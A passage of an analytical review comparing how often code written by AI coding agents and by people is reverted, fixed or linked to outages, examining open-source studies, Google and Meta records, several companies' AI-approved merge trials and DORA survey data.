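Most of these studies draw on AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. It covers Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. AIDev identifies the agent from traces such as the branch name, the account that opened the pull request or a co-author line. These labels are mostly right. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a check of 325 merged pull requests. The agent had made substantive changes to the code in 88.9% of them, a person had written the code in 6.2%, and the rest were unclear.

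AIDev doesn't represent agents' work well, though. Codex opened 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, and Claude Code opened fewer than 1%. Claude Code usually adds commits to a project directly, without a pull request under its own name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that AIDev misses 79% of the repositories where Claude Code's commits appear.

The AIDev dataset is also old. According to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, about 18 times AIDev's total. Some projects have since turned pull requests off, so new samples of pull requests will miss those projects.

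Finally, studies of merged changes leave out the changes that reviewers rejected. Pham and Ghaleb found that projects merged 76.8% of agents' closed pull requests and 82.8% of people's. If reviewers reject the worst of the agents' work, the merged changes will look better than the agents' output as a whole.

### Reverts within 90 days

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days each. For each pull request, Kraishan collected the later commits to the file it had changed most and used their messages to identify reverts.

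| Author | Merged pull requests | Share followed by a revert |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex's and Devin's odds of a revert differ from people's by more than chance would explain. Claude Code's sample is so small that its true odds could be anywhere from 40% lower than people's to 36% higher.

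The five agents' pooled revert rate is misleading because Codex supplied three quarters of their changes. The pooled rate was about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but the other four agents had a combined rate of about 13%, slightly above it.

The revert counts are imprecise. Kraishan doesn't describe any check that a revert undid the change in question rather than another change to the same file, so the result depends on how often the file is changed. If one commit in a hundred is a revert, a file with two commits in the next 90 days has a 2% chance of getting a revert, while a file with a hundred commits has a 63% chance, even if the original change was perfect in both cases. The method also misses cases where developers rewrite bad code without calling it a revert.

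Kraishan's human baseline is also a problem, because it comes from 810 repositories that contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. At least 8,000 of Codex's merged changes must therefore come from other projects. If those projects are smaller and less active, their files will have fewer reverts whoever wrote the code, which may explain some or even most of Codex's low rate.

### Follow-up fixes within 30 days

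Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also used AIDev, but they checked whether each apparent fix really repaired the change before it:

1. They listed later pull requests that the same project merged within 30 days, that carried a "fix" label and that altered at least one of the same files. They ignored overlaps in files such as changelogs, which nearly every change touches.
2. Two of the researchers read 50 of these pairs and judged whether the later pull request fixed something specific that the earlier one had introduced.
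3. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the other 4,700 or so pairs. When a researcher checked a new sample, 90% of the fixes that the model had identified were real, and this share was the same for agents' changes and people's.

Of 4,505 merged agent changes, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but the researchers could verify a fix for only 4.5%, or about a fifth of the changes with a candidate fix.

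The researchers compared agent and human changes from the same period. Projects fixed 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%), a difference of a little over one fix per hundred merged changes. Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds of change, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes were rare, the ratio of odds is nearly the same as the ratio of rates.

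This comparison is better than Kraishan's because it uses changes from the same projects and months, and a person or a tool read each fix. But it depends on only 169 fixed changes. At least 68 of the 74 fixed agent changes must be Devin's or Codex's, because the shared period left only four of Cursor's changes and no verified fixes to Copilot's, and Claude Code had only two fixed changes in the whole dataset. OpenAI released Codex in mid-May 2025, and a change had to merge by the end of that month to have a full 30 days of follow-up, so the Codex changes come from roughly its first two weeks.

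The count also misses some real fixes, including those that took longer than 30 days, changed only other files or were part of a larger piece of work. This affects both groups, though not necessarily equally.

### Why reverts and fixes give different answers

Codex looks best in Kraishan's data and worst in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues'. It had the lowest revert rate of the five agents but the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5%. Devin had the highest revert rate and a below-average fix rate, at 3.7%. (The fix rates for individual agents cover somewhat different months, so the ranking is rough.)

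One likely reason is that a developer who finds a fault can either revert the change or fix it, and a developer who can ask an agent for a fix has less reason to revert. The same agent that wrote the faulty change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes.

Suppose people and agents each make ten faulty changes. Developers revert eight of the human changes and fix two, but revert two of the agents' changes and fix eight. The agents would have a quarter of the human revert rate and four times the human fix rate, even though both made the same number of faulty changes. To count faults, a study should therefore count a change once if developers reverted or fixed it.

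The two studies also differ in how strictly they linked a later event to the original change. Like Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' candidate fixes, Kraishan's reverts are later edits to the same file that may have nothing to do with the original change. If a check showed that most of the reverts were also unrelated, the differences between agents could largely reflect how often their files were edited.

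The choice of projects also matters. Kraishan included repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required at least 500. More importantly, only the second study compared agents with people inside the same repositories.

In Rahman and colleagues' AIDev sample, developers modified 51.7% of Devin's pull requests within 30 days, compared with 46.0% of people's. But in the 31 repositories that contained both, the odds of modification were 14% lower for Devin's pull requests than for people's. Devin's overall rate was probably higher because it had worked more in projects where all code changes quickly.

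The length of the follow-up probably matters less. Half of the verified fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so extending the window to 90 days would add some fixes but perhaps not many. A defect as slow to surface as Microsoft's would have appeared after either window ended.

Rahman and colleagues also tested more systematically how such choices affect the results. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 2,802 merged pull requests to see whether developers modified agents' lines sooner than people's. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying decisions such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests, how to track a line that moves, and whether to compare code only within the same repository.

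Code from the four agents other than Devin, most clearly Copilot's, tended to last longer than human code, and this result was fairly stable. The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared code across repositories and treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines from the same project aren't independent, because one commit can rewrite hundreds of them at once, and a single pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines. After the researchers allowed for the dependence between lines within a project, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found that developers modified Devin's code sooner, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

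This is good evidence against making a confident claim about Devin yet, but it doesn't show that Devin's code is as reliable as people's. The within-repository analysis could have missed any difference smaller than about threefold. The researchers also estimate that only about one in four modifications fixed a defect, for both agents' and human code. The others did things such as extending a feature or tidying the code.

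The difference between modifications and repairs also explains why studies disagree about who maintains agents' code. People make most of the later changes to it, as the 83% figure for maintenance of AI-generated files suggested. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only verified fixes within 30 days and found that agents made most of them.

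Counting verified fixes is a better way to judge faults than counting reverts. A revert may well indicate a more serious problem, because undoing a change is often the fastest way to stop an emergency, but researchers would have to read the reverts to know. Neither count measures whether users noticed anything.

### Commits in 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus avoided AIDev's dependence on pull requests by searching the commits themselves. They used World of Code, an index of more than 180 million repositories, and looked for agents' accounts, signatures in commit messages and tags in authors' names. They then compared how often developers reverted agents' commits and human commits in the same projects:

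| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. Aider, an open-source tool that runs in the terminal, had an even lower revert rate, while OpenHands, another open-source agent, had a higher one. The researchers suggest that OpenHands' higher rate may come from its use in new projects, where people experiment more.

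All these rates are far below Kraishan's 11.5% for people. The gap is partly because a pull request can contain several commits, any of which might be reverted. But a sevenfold difference is also consistent with many of the reverts in Kraishan's data belonging to other changes.

The Claude Code result is encouraging but has at least two weaknesses. A programmer working alongside an agent can discard a bad edit before committing it, so the commits have already passed one informal check. The human group also includes some agents' work, because Codex's changes usually reach a project without the agent's name in the commit record. The census found only 843 Codex commits, although AIDev contains more than 800,000 Codex pull requests.

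Khosravani and Mockus also looked at human bug fixes and checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made it only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This seems to suggest that Claude Code introduces few bugs, but the researchers call this their weakest measure of quality because the index is missing 15% to 46% of recent commits, often including the true previous one. The measure also excludes fixes made by agents, so if Claude Code repairs many of its own mistakes, as other agents seem to, those mistakes aren't counted.

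### Breaking changes

Some faults can be detected from the structure of the code, without waiting for a later fix to reveal them. A breaking change alters something other code relies on, for example by renaming a function or removing one of its inputs. It can cause an outage if a program that still uses the old version reaches production.

In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for 17 patterns of this kind and ran it on Python pull requests from AIDev. The tool flagged 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. A patch here means the edits to one file in one commit. Two researchers checked 94 of the flagged patches, and each judged about 95% of them to be correctly flagged.

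The overall figures hide a difference between kinds of work:

| Task | Agents' patches flagged | People's patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents were safer when adding features or fixing bugs but riskier in maintenance work. This matters for outages because companies may think maintenance is the safe place to start automating. Reviewers may also be less alert to breakages in a refactoring, because it is supposed to leave behaviour unchanged.

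The figures count potential breaks, which don't necessarily cause failures. Removing an old function is often deliberate, and nobody may still be using it. Automated tests would catch many of the accidental cases. Human pull requests were also much larger, averaging about 36 patches compared with about 5 for agents, so a few enormous ones could have strongly influenced the human rates. Counting pull requests instead of patches gives rates of 11.3% for agents and 21.2% for people, but a pull request with more patches has more chances to contain a break. The contrast between tasks is more interesting than the overall gap, though it would be worth repeating the comparison on pull requests of similar size.

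### Problems found by reviewers and code checkers

The widely quoted figure that AI code has 1.7 times as many problems as human code comes from CodeRabbit, which scanned 470 open-source pull requests and counted the issues it found. CodeRabbit's sponsored article, *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, reports 194 logic and correctness errors per hundred AI pull requests, 75% more than in human ones.

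The study counted review findings, not incidents. CodeRabbit mentions that 2025 had more outages than usual but acknowledges that it can't tie them all to AI. It also sells AI code review, so it benefits if people believe AI code needs more checking.

Even if the figures are accurate, they are far from a measure of outages. If AI pull requests had 194 logic and correctness errors per hundred, 75% more than human ones, then the human ones had about 111, or more than one each on average. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a verified fix for only two or three human changes in a hundred. The samples differ, but it seems clear that most of the errors CodeRabbit counted either get corrected before merging or never bother anyone enough to fix them.

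The size of the changes may also explain part of the gap, since the article gives its error rate per pull request. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Some agents seemed to introduce many more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared once the researchers divided the number of problems by the amount of code changed. The study had no human group, so it can't show whether adjusting for size would also shrink CodeRabbit's ratio.

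Many such problems also stay in the code for a long time. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) searched for them in AI-authored commits from 6,699 repositories, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite its finding that 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the code. Some of these may be latent defects, but a warning left unfixed for months is weak evidence of an outage.

### Data on later agents

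The AIDev results describe agents from the first half of 2025, many of them within weeks of release. Several studies have more recent data.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected pull requests up to 20 November 2025 from AIDev's Python repositories. They sampled 2,275 merged agent changes and 2,275 merged human changes, with equal numbers from each repository and period, and compared how often the changes contained a commit that introduced a bug. The agents' rates were similar to people's or lower, and most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Khosravani and Mockus's figures for Claude Code also run to the autumn of 2025.

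The most recent evidence is less favourable to agents. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line that agents and people added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded which later commit changed or deleted each line and worked out why using rules, with a language model for unclear cases.

Developers altered or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's. But bug fixes altered agents' lines at a 51% higher rate (confidence interval 6% to 116%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The revert rate was 42% higher for agents, but the interval ran from 43% lower to more than three times as high, so the study doesn't show whether agents' code gets reverted more.

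The bug-fix result is close to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' ratio of 1.62, even though the two studies used different datasets, periods and units. That agreement makes it more likely that agents' merged changes need more repairs. However, both confidence intervals nearly include no difference. The line-based measure also counts a 500-line fix 500 times as much as a one-line fix, even if the one-line fault was more dangerous.

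The result may also depend on how researchers identify bug fixes. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their older AIDev sample, agents' code had a 37% higher rate of corrective changes when language models sorted the commits, but a 32% lower rate when keyword rules were applied first. Neither difference was statistically significant. The keyword version is less credible because its rules agreed poorly with human readers, whereas Xia and Miller's method agreed with a human reader on nearly all of 100 commits.

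A reasonable estimate is that agents' merged changes need perhaps 50% more bug fixes than people's, though there may be no difference. There is no consistent difference in reverts. The extra fixes could be for trivial or serious faults, so the estimate doesn't mean that agents cause 50% more outages.

In Xia and Miller's data, developers altered agents' lines sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests was associated with a rate of alteration about 6% higher. This is only a hint about autonomous changes, because the measure includes alterations for any reason, and the six project characteristics tested, including review, explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip reviews may also have weaker tests or less experienced maintainers. Isolating the effect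 of review would require comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes by the same agent in the same project, which none of these studies did.

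## What do the records of Google and Meta show?

Unlike open-source researchers, companies know which changes reached production and what happened there. Google has compared AI-written and human-written code in its own systems, and Meta has described a system that merges many changes without waiting for a person to read them. Both accounts cover far more changes than the open-source studies, but neither gives an outage rate for AI-authored changes.

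### Google's C++ changes

In a study published in August 2026, Tran and colleagues examined 3.52 million changes that Google's programmers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. Google's coding tools record the source of each byte as it is written. The researchers traced those bytes into the merged code and calculated the share that AI had generated. Across Google's major languages, that share rose from 29% to 69% over the period, excluding code of unknown origin.

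The 3.52 million changes cover all languages, but the quality comparison covers only a sample of about 350,000 C++ changes. AI's share of the C++ code rose a little less, from 28.6% to 62.8%.

| Outcome | AI-generated changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Build failures | About 1.3 times |
| Faults found by sanitizers (tools that watch a running program for errors such as misused memory) | About 1.3 times |
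| Blocking review comments, which the author must resolve before submitting | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Reverts | About 0.9 times |

AI-generated changes therefore caused more trouble before release but slightly fewer reverts afterwards. Tran and colleagues conclude that Google's automated checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors in time, and that the real burdens of AI code are maintenance and computing power.

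The size of AI-generated changes could explain much of the trouble they had before release. Their median length was 89 lines, about 2.7 times the human median of 33, but they drew only 1.92 times as many blocking comments. By that rough measure, reviewers objected less often per line of AI code than per line of human code. The researchers describe a method for comparing changes of similar size from the same month, but they call these published ratios "unadjusted".

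The AI-generated changes were larger, which makes their low revert rate more impressive, since larger changes are usually riskier. But new code made up 83% of the median AI-generated change and 60% of the median human one. Adding new code may be safer than editing existing code, as the old telephone-switch data suggested, and some of the new code may belong to features that nobody has switched on yet. Programmers may also have fixed faulty AI code without reverting it, and the study doesn't report follow-up fixes.

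It also doesn't give the revert rates themselves. A ratio of 0.9 would mean one fewer revert per thousand AI-generated changes if developers reverted 1% of human changes, and ten fewer if they reverted 10%.

A bigger limitation is that the study pools every kind of AI involvement, from autocomplete to agents that carry out whole tasks. If half the AI-generated changes came from autocomplete and had 0.7 times the human revert rate, and the other half came from agents and had 1.1 times the human rate, the pooled ratio would still be 0.9. The researchers also couldn't separate older models from newer ones, although Google replaced its models several times during the year.

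All of these changes went through Google's normal review, and the study excluded areas of code that bypass the standard process. The revert ratio therefore applies to AI code that demanding reviewers have already corrected. It is weak evidence of what would happen if Google let agents' changes through without review.

Most importantly, Tran and colleagues report no data on incidents. Meta's figures showed that a gap in reverts can differ greatly from a gap in incidents, so with a revert ratio of 0.9, AI-generated changes could cause fewer outages than human ones or considerably more.

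Google's code checkers produced slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety for AI-generated C++ than for the same amount of human-written C++ (0.94 times as many), but more about efficiency (1.23 times). Most of the excess warnings concerned untidy links between files and needless copying of data, which rarely break a service by themselves. This is some indirect evidence against the idea that AI fills code with elementary mistakes, but code checkers don't test whether a program does what its users need.

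The inefficiency might still matter for outages. Over the year, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew by 31%, and their memory use grew by 36%. Both grew by 25% for functions written mostly by people. A service that needs more memory has less to spare when traffic peaks. If it eventually runs out, the cause may be thousands of slightly wasteful changes, so investigators couldn't trace the outage to a single one. The study didn't test whether this has happened.

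### How Meta's RADAR lands changes

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its reviewers were falling behind. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review. Changes per developer had risen 51%, and if all changes had doubled in length, as human-written ones did, each developer would be producing about three times as much code to review. Agents accounted for over 80% of the rise in changes, and that growth in their work makes up more than a quarter of today's changes.

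Adams and colleagues describe how RADAR decides which changes can skip the queue:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change. It sends some kinds of work to a human reviewer regardless of the author, including open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law.
2. **Risk threshold.** RADAR checks the change's Diff Risk Score. A threshold of "P20" means that only the safest 20% of changes qualify.
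3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. Safe ones include removing unused code, adding tests and changing the formatting. The model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident, and a single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
4. **Landing.** An automated change that passes lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

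The requirements depend on where a change comes from:

| Source | Usual risk threshold | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tools that make fully specified edits | None | Meta approves the tool once, and its changes then skip the AI review |
| Tools that generate edits with AI | Safest 20% | Meta checks how the tool is set up |
| Meta's coding agent, RACER | Safest 20%, or 50% for task types with a strong record | A 60-day record for each task type and a daily limit |
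| People | Safest 5% | The author needs a suitable role and an on-call team |

If a human-written change passes these checks, its author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that passes a stricter set of checks can skip the later review too.

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so much that the risk score hardly restricts them, and relies on the AI reviewer instead.

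The 60-day record applies only to RACER's task types, which Meta calls runbooks. Each runbook is a prepared prompt for one kind of job, such as simplifying complicated functions. A runbook needs a record with no incidents and few reverts, a low rate of rejection by people, and a minimum number of landed changes.

Meta doesn't publish that minimum, which determines how well the test separates safe runbooks from average ones. At the company's average of about two outages per thousand changes, a runbook that landed 100 changes would have a clean record 82% of the time, so the test would barely distinguish the two. With 1,500 changes, an average runbook would pass only about 5% of the time. Daily limits of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook reduce the damage if a bad one passes the test. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

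### RADAR's low incident rate

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. At its busiest it reviewed about 25,000 a day. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production-incident rate of other changes.

These ratios don't compare AI with people, because RADAR handles human changes too, and the comparison group contains AI code, including agents' changes that people review as usual.

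RADAR also selects safe changes, which leaves the remaining changes riskier on average. Suppose half of a company's changes never cause incidents and the other half cause 4 incidents per thousand changes, for an overall average of 2. If an automatic system takes the harmless half, the incident rate outside that system doubles to 4 per thousand, even though nobody has become less careful.

The denominator adds another uncertainty, because Meta calculates both rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that RADAR didn't land. If none of those reached production, the rates per landed change would be about 1.6 times as high. The incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate just over half. But if people later approved and landed many of those changes, the published rates combine changes landed by RADAR with changes landed by people.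 The rates for the changes RADAR landed itself could then be even lower than Meta reports, because its review had raised doubts about the others.

Adams and colleagues also say that Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% without making production less safe. They give only one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 changes, which doesn't really test this claim, because a rise in incidents after the switch could be hidden in the total.

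A footnote about the incidents that did occur is more useful. Experts examined all of them and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any. If they were right, skipping human review didn't cause those incidents. But it is hard to judge in hindsight what a reviewer would have noticed, and the experts were assessing their own company's system.

Meta doesn't give the number of incidents, but we can estimate it roughly. If other changes cause about 2 incidents per thousand, 535,290 changes at a fiftieth of that rate would cause about 21, compared with over a thousand for the same number of average changes. This is strong evidence that a company with good tests and gradual releases can land hundreds of thousands of carefully chosen changes with very few incidents, without requiring a person to read them first.

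It is much weaker evidence that human review adds nothing, because the changes might have been safer with a reviewer. To find out, Meta would need to take changes that qualify for RADAR, send a random half to human reviewers and compare the two halves. The existing results also don't extend to the riskier changes that RADAR rejects, where a reviewer would probably find more problems.

### Other companies that skip human review

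Vercel, a web-hosting company, has published something closer to that comparison. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that labels each pull request as high or low risk. Low-risk ones can merge without a person's approval. Before the trial, Vercel decided to stop it if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%, or if rollbacks tripled.

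Vercel's programmers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. This doesn't show that review makes changes worse, because if review had no effect, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time by chance. The changes also weren't assigned to the two groups at random. Engineers could ask for a review, and they probably did so more often when they were unsure of a change.

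The trial is better evidence of how much selection matters. Across both groups, the revert rate for low-risk changes was about 0.17%, a tenth of Vercel's usual rate. If choosing low-risk changes can lower reverts that much, it could easily explain why RADAR's changes are reverted a third as often as other changes at Meta.

Vercel also traced each rollback to the change that triggered it and found that none of those changes had been approved automatically. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled that change high risk, and a human reviewer had approved it. Human approval therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though this is only one case. The model also labels about 8% of security changes as low risk. Some of those may be harmless, but a serious mistake among them could be too rare to appear in 671 changes.

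The trial sorted changes by risk and not by author, so it doesn't compare agents with people. Intercom, a customer-service software company, does make that comparison, and the gap looks enormous. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* gives these revert rates:

| Code | AI-authored changes | Human-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| Backend (the part that runs on servers) | 0.53% | 5.39% |
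| Frontend (the part that users see) | 0.22% | 2.00% |

The tenfold gap probably comes more from differences in the tasks than from whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Agents now drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write by hand are likely to be unusual. If agents wrote 93% of the backend changes, the overall revert rate would be about 0.87%. If the rate was also about 0.87% before Intercom used agents, the whole gap could come from agents taking the easy work and leaving people with the changes most likely to be reverted. Intercom could largely settle this by publishing its overall revert rate over time.

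Intercom attributes the low rate partly to its automated approval system. But that system approves only about 19% of pull requests without a human reviewer, so it can't explain the outcome of most AI-authored changes. Intercom reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 automatically approved changes. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, it shipped 497 changes that Claude wrote and AI approved, but it gives no separate revert rate for those.

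Intercom's downtime figures are closer to what customers experience. Over nine months, downtime from faulty code changes fell 35% while the number of deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. This makes it unlikely that agents made Intercom's releases much more dangerous. But the figures can't isolate the effect of AI authorship, because the company changed its review process at the same time and encouraged smaller changes by refusing to approve large ones automatically. One long outage before the change could also account for much of the fall.

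Customer.io, a marketing software company, counts production incidents directly. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports none after 500 AI-approved pull requests. At Meta's average rate, 500 changes would cause one outage on average and none 37% of the time. Fairly ordinary changes and some luck could therefore produce Customer.io's record, and the true rate could be as high as about 6 per thousand changes.

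All three companies chose to publish successful trials, and a company whose trial went badly would have less reason to publish it. Other companies publish only how much more code they produce. Uber found that its heaviest AI users opened 52% more pull requests than colleagues who used AI less, but Orosz notes that the company's account of its AI tools didn't mention product quality.

### Anthropic's code and incidents

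AI laboratories should have the most informative records, because AI writes most of their code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its authorship tracing has gaps and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools rather than people.

The company doesn't publish an incident rate by author, but it does report what its staff think of the code. Many believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Their judgement may be good, but it is about whether the code works and is easy to build on, not how often it takes down a service.

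Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which other programs use Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. A record of outages caused by AI changes would not include this improvement in reliability, although a monthly outage rate might.

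Anthropic's outage count is a poor measure of its code quality. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) linked the company's periodic outages to demand that strained its computing capacity. Traffic to the main API grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026). A service growing that fast could fail more often even if its code were improving.

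Anthropic's public incident notices don't always separate these causes. *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident on 16 June that lasted just under two hours. About 10% of requests failed, at first across all Sonnet and Opus models and later on Opus 4.8 alone. If the share of failed requests stands in for the share of users affected, the incident was equivalent to a full outage of at most 12 minutes. The notice reports that engineers applied a fix, but it doesn't identify the cause or state whether a code change was involved, so an outside researcher couldn't attribute the incident to AI or to people.

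Some of Anthropic's worst-received changes would not count as outages. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026) traced complaints about worse answers to three changes. One altered the default amount of reasoning, another was meant to save work but discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, and the third was an instruction meant to make answers less wordy. Orosz describes a different fault, on the claude.ai website, that erased the first words paying customers typed while the page loaded. Anthropic fixed it within three days of his public complaint. Nobody has shown who wrote the faulty code, though Orosz assumes that AI wrote much of the site.

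Anthropic's methods of checking code also make its experience hard to apply elsewhere. The team behind Claude Code combines automated tests and AI reviewers with human approval for riskier changes, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). The team aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more incidents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Few human authors would get that much scrutiny, and another company using the same model might not pay for it.

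When Anthropic moved its main API from the programming language Python to Rust, Claude wrote a first version of the central part in about a week. Checking it was harder, because customers relied on quirks that the tests didn't cover. Anthropic checked the new API against the existing one, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. This is a strong check for a replacement, but it can't be used for a new feature, which has no older version.

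Anthropic could probably calculate rough outage rates for code written by Claude and code written by people. It can attribute most merged lines to Claude, and it identified bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai when it tested its AI reviewer. Matching those bugs to the authorship records would show how many incidents began in each group's code. The company would still have to adjust for the difficulty of the work, but even the unadjusted counts would be more informative than anything AI laboratories seem to have published.

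## Do organisations that use more AI have more outages?

Because separate outage rates for AI-written and human-written changes are not available, much of the public debate relies on comparing teams or companies by how much AI they use. In the two largest studies of this kind, heavier AI use is associated with less stable releases and more recorded incidents. Neither study shows that AI-written changes caused the difference. The most alarming result, a tripling of incidents per pull request, conflicts with other figures in the same study.

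### DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 workers

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey of technology workers in June and July 2025. The researchers turned the answers into an effect size in four steps:

1. They asked how much people had relied on AI at work in the past three months, how much they trusted its output, and how often they used it when they had a task to complete. People tended to answer all three questions alike, so the researchers combined the answers into one adoption score.
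2. They made an instability score from two of DORA's standard measures, the change failure rate and the rework rate.
3. They used a regression to compare people with similar traits, workplaces and processes but different adoption scores.
4. They expressed the result in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary between people. An effect of 0.1 means that if one person's adoption score is a standard deviation higher than another's, that person's instability score is a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average.

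Of the ten outcomes in the study, AI adoption was linked more strongly to instability than to any other except individual effectiveness. But all ten links were weak. The scale on DORA's chart ends at 0.2, and even an effect of 0.2 would mean AI adoption explains only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in instability.

If change failure rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across respondents, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be one percentage point, such as a rise in a team's rate from 5% to 6%.

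DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the same rise in its sample calculator, but as an assumption that companies can replace with their own figures. The calculator also assumes that AI increases deployments from 50 to 56 a year, so failures rise from 2.5 to 3.36. If each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, the extra cost is $344,000 a year, a figure that InfoQ (2026) repeated. About a third of it comes from the increase in deployments and the rest from the increase in the failure rate, neither of which DORA measured.

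The adoption score is a poor measure of how much code AI wrote, because DORA designed it so that software developers wouldn't score higher merely for using AI to code. The score also includes trust in AI, which could hide part of the link between adoption and instability. If an AI tool causes an outage and its users stop trusting it, their adoption scores fall while their instability scores rise.

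DORA's 2024 survey estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput (the speed and volume of releases). By 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. The 2024 and 2025 estimates use different units, so it is hard to tell whether the link with instability has become stronger or weaker.

In 2025 DORA stopped calling its estimates "effects" and described them as comparisons, because it couldn't be sure what caused the differences. Its summary still makes a causal claim, that AI adoption "still increases delivery instability". Harvey, who leads DORA, said in Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* that people who use more AI are more likely to roll back changes. That is a fair description of the survey results, but it doesn't show that these people would roll back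 fewer changes if they used less AI.

People with higher adoption scores also reported better code. If they are right, the instability may come from the release process. Google Cloud (2025) suggests that AI produces more changes than companies' tests and other controls can handle. Extra changes would raise the change failure rate only if they weakened the checks on each one, for example by leaving reviewers less time. Alternatively, people may overrate the code AI writes for them.

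DORA tested whether instability matters less when AI also helps teams fix faults quickly, as some people argue. It found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm, and unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout.

The 2026 report uses the 2025 survey results and treats the instability as a temporary effect of learning to use AI. Harvey had similarly told TechTarget (2025) that teams would get faster before they became more stable. This may prove right, but each survey covers only one point in time, and so far the link between AI use and instability has appeared in both years.

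DORA belongs to Google Cloud, which sells AI tools, and other companies sponsor its annual report. Google has little to gain from a finding that AI use is associated with unstable releases, which makes the finding more credible. It has more to gain if customers believe that investing in better platforms will solve the problem.

### Faros's data on 22,000 developers

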